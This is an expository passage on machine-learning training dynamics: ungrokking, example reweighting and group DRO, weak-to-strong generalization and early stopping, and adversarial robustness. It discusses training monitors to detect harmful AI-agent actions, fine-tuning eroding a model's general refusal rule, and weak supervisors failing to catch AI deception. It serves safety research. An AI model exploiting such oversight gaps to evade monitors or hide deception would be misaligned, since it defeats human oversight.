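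This is evidence that abilities can improve while the loss on some of the data is flat, but it differs from grokking in the toy tasks. The model had not fitted its training text exactly, and its scores did not jump from chance to nearly perfect. It also kept training on new text, so the gains may have come from that text rather than from a slow change in how it handled the old samples. Because the study analyzed an existing run, it could not test whether weight decay determined the timing.

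The weight-decay timescale is still useful for comparing stages of training. *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining was long enough for weight decay to erase nearly all of the starting weights, but in a typical fine-tuning run, weight decay has almost no time to change the solution that training finds first. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1, for example, ZAYA1-8B's 1,480 reinforcement learning steps would shrink the weights by only about 0.15%.

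### Longer training can also make a model worse

Late training favours a certain kind of solution, and whether that solution is better depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a diagonal network like those in Woodworth and colleagues' work. When only three features determined the labels, the early kernel solution did badly on new data and the late solution did well. They then chose data that an l2 maximum-margin classifier separates well. The network reached perfect training and test accuracy early, but its test accuracy suddenly dropped with longer training on the same data with the same algorithm, which they call "misgrokking".

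Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, found that changing the data can reverse grokking. In their account, a network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights to produce large outputs. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical dataset size, memorization therefore needs smaller weights than the general rule, and weight decay favours it.

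This account predicts that a network that has learned the rule will lose it if training continues on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called the effect "ungrokking". They also confirmed the account's prediction that networks trained on datasets near the critical size can generalize only partially. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts both results as evidence for the account.

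A safety test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. If developers continue training after the test, a nearly constant training loss is weak evidence that the model's behaviour on new inputs has stayed the same. Ungrokking is the most relevant warning for fine-tuning, where a model often trains repeatedly on a small dataset that may have too few examples to preserve a rule it learned earlier. A model might keep refusing the harmful requests in its fine-tuning data while losing the more general rule behind those refusals. Nobody has shown that this happens through the same mechanism in a large language model, but evaluators can check for it by testing on requests that differ from the training examples.

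Evaluators can also use the weight-decay timescale to decide when to test again. When ηκ summed over the steps since the last test reaches 1, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by a factor of about 2.7, so a new test is worthwhile even if the loss has hardly moved. A small sum is weaker evidence that testing can wait, because weak features and Adam's late change of bias follow other timescales, and gradient steps on new data can change a model much faster than weight decay does.

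## Does giving some examples more weight change the trained model?

A developer who trains a monitor to detect harmful actions by an AI agent may have 999 harmless examples for every harmful one. A monitor that labels every action harmless would be 99.9% accurate on this data, and the average training loss depends almost entirely on the harmless examples. The developer could multiply the loss on each harmful example by a larger number, but in some training limits this has no effect on the final model.

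### Importance weighting and group DRO

The standard form of this remedy is importance weighting, in which training minimizes

L = Σ qᵢℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and qᵢ is its example weight. The classical choice for qᵢ is the example's probability in the situation the developer cares about, divided by its probability in the training data. If harmful actions make up 0.1% of the data and the developer wants both classes to count equally, each harmful example gets a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500 and each harmless one about 0.5.

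Weighting changes the trained model when the model cannot fit every label. Suppose 10% of the actions that match a description are harmful, and the monitor's only input is the description. With the logistic loss and plenty of data, unweighted training gives a predicted probability of harm of 0.1. If each harmful example counts ten times, the prediction rises to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53.

Importance weighting requires the developer to choose the weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead adjusted them during training with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. At each step, the algorithm updates the weight gₖ of group k,

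gₖ ← gₖ exp(νLₖ)

where Lₖ is the group's training loss and ν is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With ν = 0.01, a group whose loss is higher than another's by 1 gains about 1% in relative weight per step. The developer has to define the groups in advance, so the method mainly helps with failures that someone has already thought of.

### Why the example weights drop out

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a negative result that covers both methods and any other scheme that reweights examples during training. The linear case assumes a model with more parameters than training examples, linearly independent inputs and squared-error loss. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to the same values that unweighted training would reach from the same starting point.

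The proof is short. Each step of gradient descent is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η Σ qᵢ (θ(k)·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The parameter change θ − θ(0) is always a linear combination of the inputs xᵢ, so it stays in the space they span. If two solutions in this space both fit all the data, they make the same prediction on every training example, so their difference v satisfies v·xᵢ = 0 for all i. Since v is also a linear combination of the inputs, v·v = 0 and the two solutions are identical. The example weights can change the path training takes through this space, but the space contains only one solution that fits the data.

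For example, take two training examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, and give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Under gradient flow from zero, the predictions are

1 − e^(−0.9t) and 1 − e^(−0.1t)

At t = 5, they are 0.989 and 0.393, so a model that stops here fits the first example much better than the second. At t = 100, both are above 0.9999. The example weights determine how fast the model learns each example but don't affect the solution it converges to.

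Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained it without weighting the examples, with importance weights, and with group DRO. In all three runs, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same values.

Zhai and colleagues also extended the theorem to very wide networks trained with squared loss, a small enough learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values. At the end of training, the weighted and unweighted networks' outputs on any new input of bounded size differ by at most order width^(−1/4). The proof approximates the network by its linearization. They report a flaw in Lee and colleagues' earlier proof of that approximation, and they fix it by starting the final layer's weights at zero.

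### Classifiers forget the example weights slowly

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains theoretically why the effect of importance weights fades for linear classifiers on separable data. In the limit, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution whatever the weights are. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

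This limit is much further away than the one for squared loss. If we treat the two examples above as a classification problem with the exponential loss, and give both the label +1, the parameters under gradient flow are

log(1 + 0.9t) and log(1 + 0.1t)

Their ratio must reach 1 before the example weights stop mattering. It is 0.53 at t = 100, when the squared-loss model has essentially finished training, and only 0.84 at t = 1,000,000.

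How long this affects predictions depends on the input. The model trained without example weights labels the new input (1, −1.5) as −1 from the start, while the model trained with them labels it as +1 until t is about 800. For (1, −1.1), which is closer to the final boundary, the two models' labels differ until t is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰. A developer could therefore see the effect of the example weights disappear on typical test inputs while it persists on borderline ones.

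### How quickly the effect fades in neural networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or about 625,000 steps, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. The effect also faded when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could still fit every label.

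The choice of weights had about as little effect on the trained model as the random start. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. With the weighting fixed, 78% of the random starts gave the same label.

Ordinary training runs often end before the effect of the weights has faded. The team also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle.

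*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early benefit with a simplified two-layer model trained by gradient flow from very small initial weights. If common classes have 100 times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training takes 10 times as long to learn the last distinction between classes as the first. Weighting examples in inverse proportion to the square root of class frequency reduces that ratio to about 1.3. Both runs end at the same solution. In a small test on four digits, two of them with ten times as many images as the others, a network trained without re-weighting took 183 steps to begin telling the two rare digits apart. With re-weighting, the network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

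### Regularization can keep the effect

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually indicate a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst-performing group.

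| Dataset | Training method | Trained to convergence | Strong l2 penalty | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unweighted | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Unweighted | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Unweighted | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

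At convergence, unweighted training and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, and on CelebA and MultiNLI group DRO made almost no difference. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network could no longer fit every training example, so it mattered which examples were given more weight. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, unweighted training got 36% of the worst group's training examples right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

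The 17-point gain on Waterbirds at convergence is an exception to the pattern. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only linear models and very wide networks. The Waterbirds network also used batch normalization, which rescales activations within each batch, and Byrd and Lipton found that example weights can continue to have an effect in networks that use it. But the CelebA network had the same architecture and showed no gain.

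The regularization has to be strong. Sagawa and colleagues raised the l2 penalty to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, and a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. Zhai and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with squared loss, a regularized weighted model whose training loss is below L differs from the unregularized, unweighted one by at most order √L. In the two-example model, an l2 penalty of strength κ gives predictions of

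0.9/(0.9 + κ) and 0.1/(0.1 + κ)

These are 0.9 and 0.5 when κ = 0.1, so the weights have a lasting effect, but 0.999 and 0.990 when κ = 0.001, so the effect almost disappears. Byrd and Lipton also found that the type of regularization matters: an l2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that robustness to rare groups requires either methods other than reweighting or new loss functions. If this means that reweighting cannot help in practice, the early-stopping results show that the conclusion is too broad. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge these results but consider the tasks easy, and they cite benchmarks of real applications on which reweighting did not significantly beat unweighted training even with early stopping.

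### Losses and datasets that preserve the weights

Wang and colleagues still reweighted the examples but changed the loss. They attributed the failure to the exponential tail of the logistic loss, so they used a loss whose tail falls as an inverse power of m (output times label), such as 1/m. In the two-example classifier, each parameter then grows in proportion to the cube root of qᵢt, so the ratio between them stays at (1/9)^(1/3), or about 0.48, however long training lasts.

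The cube root also means that the weights must be larger than usual. Wang and colleagues proved that, for two clusters of data in which one class has τ times as many examples as the other, a weight of about τ³ on the rare class gives good performance. That weight is 1,000 for a 10:1 imbalance. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8 on balanced test data when the imbalance is severe. For image networks trained past the point of fitting all their data, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the weighted standard loss. It was competitive with other specialized methods, but so was discarding examples from the common groups, which, unlike reweighting, changes which points determine the margin.

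Example weights also keep their effect if the model is too small to fit the data. This often happens when developers retrain only the last layer of a network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case with squared loss and two Gaussian clusters. If s is the rare class's share of the data and δ is the number of features per training example, the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

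(1 − s)/s + ((1 − s)/s − 1) · δ/(2s − δ)

With s = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives a weight of 7, while the usual choice, the ratio of class frequencies, is 4. The formula works only if δ is less than 2s, so the number of rare examples must exceed half the number of features. A linear probe on 1,000 features would therefore need more than 500 examples of harmful behaviour before any weight could equalize its error rates. With fewer, the rare class has the higher error rate at every weight.

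### Weighting in language-model training

The theorem doesn't apply to language-model pretraining because the loss stays far from zero. Developers usually adjust the mixture of data sources rather than the loss. *DataFlex* (2026) distinguishes data mixing, which changes how often training samples each source, from reweighting, which changes how much each sample counts. At a given point in training, doubling a source's share relative to the others changes the average gradient in the same direction as doubling the weight on its loss. But doubling the share also changes how much text the model sees from that source and how noisy the gradient is.

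*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of weighting by keeping the data fixed. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for every token of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the loss on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%.

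The team then automatically weighted examples in inverse proportion to the square root of their domain's current loss, and added code to the data. The gain on GSM8K was 14.8 points after 120 billion tokens and 17.1 after 240 billion, and the gains on the other four benchmarks also grew. These gains should have shrunk if the effect were fading as it did in Byrd and Lipton's networks. However, each result comes from a single run, and the benchmarks measured capabilities rather than safety.

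These weights could still become irrelevant in a different limit, where capacity and data are unlimited. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work in statistics showed importance weights may have no effect when a model can represent the true rule. If a passage reveals its source, a language model in this limit would learn the same predictions for it however much weight that source got. Weighting helps real models because they have to divide limited capacity and training steps between sources.

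Developers also use group DRO to choose data mixtures. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes one such method, DoReMi, which gives more weight to sources on which the model does worst compared with a reference model. In a single pass over the data, the loss estimates are noisy and the weights can swing widely, which is a bigger problem here than fading. DoReMi therefore averages the weights over the run.

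Repeating data brings a training run closer to the theorem's conditions, and regularization then matters more. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay did not help standard language models trained in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, but that removing it severely hurt models trained on 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times.

For safety, the theorem is most relevant to fine-tuning on a small set of dangerous requests that the model sees many times. If the model eventually fits every example, giving the dangerous ones more weight may have done little more than make it learn them sooner. A developer can check by training an unweighted copy and comparing the two models on held-out dangerous requests. If they perform equally well, adding new kinds of dangerous examples will probably help more than increasing the weight, because new examples change which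 solutions fit the data.

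## Why must a model trained by a weaker supervisor stop early?

Reweighting assumes that the labels are correct. In some safety training they won't be, because people may be unable to judge what a more capable AI system is doing. For example, a reviewer might not be able to tell whether a very large program is safe to run. Researchers study this problem by fine-tuning a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker model (the teacher), which stands in for the human supervisor. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student ends up more accurate than the teacher. Debate, another form of oversight, tries to improve the supervisor's judgments instead.

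In the limit of unlimited data and training time, a student that can represent the teacher's function will reproduce it exactly, including its mistakes. The student can do better than the teacher only if something keeps it from reaching this limit.

### Early experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They measured how much of the performance gap the student recovered:

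(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on true labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 language-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but could recover over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the third task, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is the closest of the three to real safety training.

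When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning to predict the teacher's mistakes. It could not have been memorizing repeated examples, because it had not yet seen any example twice. More labels from the same teacher would only help it learn those mistakes. Stopping at the best step would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task.

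### Why the student learns the signal before the errors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a large pretrained model. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights, so the network is always in the kernel regime. Teacher and student differ only in width. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and the best output weights those neurons allow. The student is much wider, starts with output weights of zero, and trains on the teacher's outputs by gradient flow, with squared loss and unlimited data.

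As in the kernel example with two similar inputs, the student learns each component eᵢ of a function at its own speed, ψᵢ. If cᵢ is the size of component i in the teacher's function, the student's function after training time t is

f(x; t) = Σ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) cᵢ eᵢ(x)

At t = 0, the student outputs zero for every input. As t goes to infinity, the factor in front of each cᵢ approaches 1, and the student converges to the teacher. Simple components tend to have the largest ψ, so the student learns them first. A narrow teacher's errors lie mostly in more complicated components, near the limit of what it can represent, so the student learns them late.

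Suppose the true function is a single component with ψ = 1, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. A teacher with the best possible output weights and an error of 0.01 contains 0.99 times the true function plus spurious components. The missing 1% of the true function contributes 0.0001 to the teacher's error, and the spurious components contribute the other 0.0099. If all the spurious components have ψ = 0.01, the student develops as follows.

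| Training time t | Share of the teacher's signal learned | Share of the spurious components learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.14 |
| 7.5 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.00016 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.0041 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |

The student does best at about t = 7.5, when its error is about 60 times smaller than the teacher's. By t = 1,000, it has lost the whole advantage.

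### The limit on improvement

In this example, the student's error can't fall below 0.0001, however slowly it learns the spurious components. The student multiplies each of the teacher's components by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can suppress the spurious ones but can't raise 0.99 to 1. The remaining error is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, the square of the teacher's error. If the spurious components had ψ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a student stopped at t = 10 would come within 1% of this minimum.

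For general targets, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error, no matter when training stops. The same bound holds for a chain of students where each trains the next, because each new student can only shrink the components further.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out when a student's error can be as low as the square of its teacher's. Their inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and they group the components of a function by degree, much like the degree of a polynomial. In networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, learning a component of degree k takes a training time of about d^(k+1). For a target of degree 2 and a teacher with d³ neurons, the teacher's error is about 1/d and the best student's is about 1/d². If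 d = 100 and we ignore constants, the student learns the target on a timescale of 10⁶. Most of the teacher's errors have degree 4 or higher and take at least 10¹⁰ to learn, which leaves a wide window between the two in which to stop training.

These formulas assume that the random features behave like Gaussian variables. Oliveira and Paquette did not prove this for ReLU networks, but their simulations, with d between 8 and 28, matched the formulas closely.

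The bound also assumes that the student starts from zero. A pretrained student may already contain true components that the teacher lacks, so it can beat the bound. But if component i starts at size sᵢ, only sᵢe^(−ψᵢt) of it remains after time t. Long training on the teacher's labels therefore erases what the student learned in pretraining, as well as adding the teacher's errors.

### Targets with several components

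One stopping time may not suit every part of a target. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with a large component of degree 2 and a small one of degree 4, which makes up about d⁻⁵ of the target. The teacher has d⁵ neurons and an error of about d⁻³. If training stops before the student learns the degree-4 component, the student is left with an error of about d⁻⁵. If training stops later, the student also copies the teacher's degree-4 errors, which are also about d⁻⁵. No stopping time reduces the student's error to the square of the teacher's, which would be d⁻⁶. The best student's error is the teacher's error to the power 5/3. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 gives a student error of about 0.0005, compared with 0.0001 if the error were squared.

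Early stopping is even less useful for components that the teacher can't represent. If cᵢ is zero, the student's component is also zero at every t. In another of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the teacher has only d³ neurons and misses nearly all of a degree-4 component that makes up about 1/d of the target. Even the best student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor. By analogy, if human raters never recognize some kind of deception, a student that starts from zero could not learn to recognize it from their ratings, no matter when training stops.

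### Finite data and learned features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reaches more optimistic conclusions for students that learn their own features from a finite dataset. In its model, some examples contain an easy pattern, some a hard pattern, and some both. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy pattern, so it guesses at random on examples that contain only the hard one. But it correctly labels examples that contain both, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those. The student thus acquires a feature that the teacher cannot represent, which is impossible in the random-feature theory. The two patterns must appear together often enough in the data for this to work.

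Early stopping is not always necessary in this setting. If the dataset is small relative to the number of dimensions, the student can fit the teacher's wrong labels by memorizing noise specific to each example, which may do little harm on new inputs. Oh and colleagues proved that a student trained to nearly zero loss does well if the number of examples is above a threshold, and fails on many of the hard examples if the number is below a similar threshold. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the share of examples that contain both patterns, so halving that share quadruples the data required.

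A student with abundant data can provably predict the true labels almost perfectly early in training, while it still disagrees with the teacher's wrong labels. The proof doesn't cover later training, but in the same study's experiments, the student's accuracy often fell back to the teacher's level or below. On artificial data with a teacher that was 85% accurate, a student trained on 75 examples ended up about as accurate as the teacher, and one trained on 2,000 ended up better. With 20,000 examples, the student was almost perfect early on and then got worse.

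A test on modified images of handwritten digits showed a similar but weaker pattern. With 500 examples, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher after 300 epochs. With 1,000 it was 2.4 points more accurate, and with 2,500 only 0.7 points more accurate. Results varied between runs by about as much as these differences, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with the theory that more weak labels bring a run closer to the limit in which the student copies the teacher, which makes early stopping more important.

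### Choosing a stopping time without true labels

The best time to stop training depends on which parts of the supervisor's function are correct, and a supervisor who knew that would not need a student. When the student learns a component slowly, the supervisor can't tell from the labels alone whether that component is an error, which calls for stopping early, or correct, which calls for training longer.

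*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for linear students with a fixed stopping time. It constructs two situations with the same inputs, teacher labels and trained student, but different true functions. In one, the teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its teacher. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish the two situations, but a small number of true labels is. When a developer is choosing between several teachers, the number of labels required depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student.

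It is easier to decide when to stop training if labels are wrong at random than if they come from a weak teacher. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends stopping when accuracy on held-out noisy labels begins to fall. If 20% of the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, a classifier with true accuracy a agrees with a share 0.2 + 0.6a of them, so the most accurate classifier also has the highest agreement. A weak teacher's errors follow patterns that a student can learn, so a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would agree with every held-out label, including the wrong ones. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping based on weak labels recovered about 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping based on true labels.

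Another method for mislabelled data needs no held-out labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count how many of the network's training-set predictions change from one epoch to the next, and stop training when this number reaches its first minimum. In their image classifiers, the number rose again once the network began to fit the mislabelled examples. A student might learn a teacher's systematic errors more smoothly, without any such rise.

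### Making the stopping time matter less

Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. On language tasks with a large gap between the two models, the term reduced the advantage of using true labels to choose when to stop from 15 percentage points to about 5. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, the method can help only where the student's confident predictions are usually right.

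Developers can also remove wrong labels before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's answers was correct, and kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. In one test on multiple-choice questions, the teacher was right 43% of the time and the student 73.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen teacher labels raised the student's accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for filtered teacher labels and 81.2% for true labels.

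Training the filter requires true labels, but these can come from a different dataset with the same answer format. The filter was less reliable when the format changed. Filtering can also remove too much. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that simply discarding wrong labels can leave a student poorly prepared for hard questions.

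The largest recent gain came from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods for a total of 800 hours. The best method recovered 97% of the gap on a chat-preference task, compared with 23% for two researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents' methods relied on signals that need no true labels, such as whether the student's preference stays the same when the two answers swap places. At least one method trained for a fixed number of epochs.

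But the agents could score as many attempts as they liked against the true labels, so they still relied on those labels to choose which methods to keep. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. It also reports that a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant improvement.

A developer could instead find a good stopping time on tasks that experts can check and reuse it on tasks they can't. That time may not transfer, because in the random-feature theory the best stopping time depends on the target. Complicated components of the target take longer to learn, so a stopping time chosen on simple tasks may be too early for hard ones. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, a student that stops before it has learned the target's main component has a large error even if the teacher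 is nearly perfect. A small set of expert-checked labels from the hard tasks would be a safer guide, even if each label is expensive.

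## What do limit theorems prove about robustness to attack?

A weak supervisor's errors are unintentional, but an attacker chooses a model's inputs or training data to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that an otherwise accurate classifier gets wrong. Data poisoning changes some of the training data instead, and a backdoor attack changes both the training data and the trained model's input.

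Developers can test a model against known attacks, but a stronger attack may appear later. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes the model's output. The budget might allow a change of at most 0.1 in each number of the input. Theorems about the limit of infinite training time describe how robust a trained network will be, and taking the limit of infinite width makes some certificates possible to compute.

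### Why the largest margin can be easy to attack

A linear classifier with a larger l2 margin is more robust. In a network with several layers, the margin is scaled by the norm of all the weights and no longer equals the distance an attacker has to move an input.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the two can conflict. They studied two-layer networks with ReLU activations, max(0, z). Each of the m training inputs consists of d numbers and has length √d, and any two are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs, m must be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

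Their simplest example has d exactly orthogonal inputs, half with label +1 and half with label −1. Two networks each assign one neuron to every training example xⱼ with label yⱼ:

f(x) = Σ yⱼ max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1)

g(x) = Σ yⱼ max(0, xⱼ·x/d)

Both networks output exactly the right label on every training example. The second has smaller weights, so its margin is larger after scaling. But for any training input, all its neurons except the correct one sit exactly at the threshold where they begin to respond. A small change to the input can push many of them slightly over that threshold, and together they outweigh the correct neuron. A change of length 2.8 is enough to turn an output of 1 into −1, however large d is. In the first network, the other neurons are far below their thresholds, and no change shorter than √d/2 (50 for d = 10,000) reverses the output.

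The general theorem proves that every stationary point of the margin problem has the second network's weakness. If both labels are reasonably common, an input change of length about √(d/m) reverses the output on every training example. Gradient flow converges to such a point whenever the loss goes to zero, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. Its data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. If gradient flow gets the training loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, it converges to a network that classifies new inputs almost perfectly. But a change to the input of length about √(d/k) reverses nearly all of its answers, while another network of the same kind withstands any change up to √d/8.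 The trained network resembles a linear classifier that adds up the evidence for all k clusters, so an attacker can exploit all k directions at once. Near any cluster, the robust network responds only to that cluster's direction.

The conditions on the data are strict. With 100 clusters, exactly orthogonal centres and examples at a distance of about 1 from their centre, they require about 44,000 input dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The effect seems more general, because Vardi and colleagues also found it in experiments with far more training examples than their theorem allows. In those experiments, one small change reversed the output for all the examples near the margin, which usually made up more than 90% of the training set. To get close to the limit, the researchers trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps.

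### Does stopping earlier avoid the problem?

Both theorems describe only the endpoint of training, so a network stopped earlier might be more robust. For a similar problem with exactly orthogonal clusters, *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that each neuron has nearly learned the average of all the cluster centres in its class after about 1/η steps. The network is then almost perfectly accurate on unmodified inputs but almost always wrong under changes of length about √(d/k). This weakness, like overconfidence, appears long before training reaches the limit.

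The proof assumes very small initial weights, a very small learning rate and a number of dimensions of at least order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, that is 10 billion dimensions for ten clusters. But in an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the neurons had already learned averages after 100 iterations.

More detailed labels can remove the weakness. Li and colleagues proved that if the network learns to predict which cluster an input belongs to, instead of only its class, each neuron learns a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier withstands input changes of order √d, which is the best possible. Other networks fit the detailed labels just as well and remain easy to attack, so the robustness comes from gradient descent's implicit bias, which helps in this case. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten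 labels were also more accurate under attack than networks trained with two.

A different nonlinearity can have a similar effect. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) multiplied each neuron's ReLU output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. If a neuron points at the average of nine orthogonal cluster centres, its cosine with each centre is 1/3. Multiplying by the squared cosine reduces the neuron's response to a ninth, so neurons that point at a single cluster have an advantage. With 100 clusters and centres of length 1, the ordinary classifier fails when the input changes by about 0.1, and the modified one fails at about 0.71.

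Min and Vidal proved these robustness figures for two idealized classifiers. They conjectured that training finds these classifiers, and supported the conjecture with experiments and a proof about the early phase of training on simplified data. Li and colleagues later proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks in their own setting.

Sometimes the limit is robust and the difficulty is reaching it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0. After t steps of gradient descent, the boundary is at roughly

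b/log t

where b depends on the starting weights. They call this rate prohibitively slow, and it is if the boundary has to be exactly right. But if b = 1, the boundary is at about 0.14 after 1,000 steps, so the closer training point already has 86% of the best possible distance. A million steps raise this to 93%. How much the slow rate matters depends on how lopsided the starting weights are.

### How robustness changes during training

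The strongest practical defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with the worst version the budget allows. For a linear classifier with weights w and a budget of r per input number, the loss on each example has a simple form:

log(1 + e^(−m + r‖w‖₁))

Here m is the output times the label, as before, and ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that if some linear classifier can withstand every allowed attack, gradient descent on this loss with any constant learning rate converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack. After t steps, the error in direction is at most of order log log t / log t, and they give an example where it is of that order.

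The example has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and r = 0.25. Ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1), and adversarial training to (1, 0). Scaled to length 1, these directions are 0.46 apart. After a million steps of adversarial training, the formula still gives an error of about 0.19. For this dataset, the slow convergence reduces robustness only slightly, since the margin under attack is 0.224 in the direction (2, 1) and 0.25 in the direction (1, 0).

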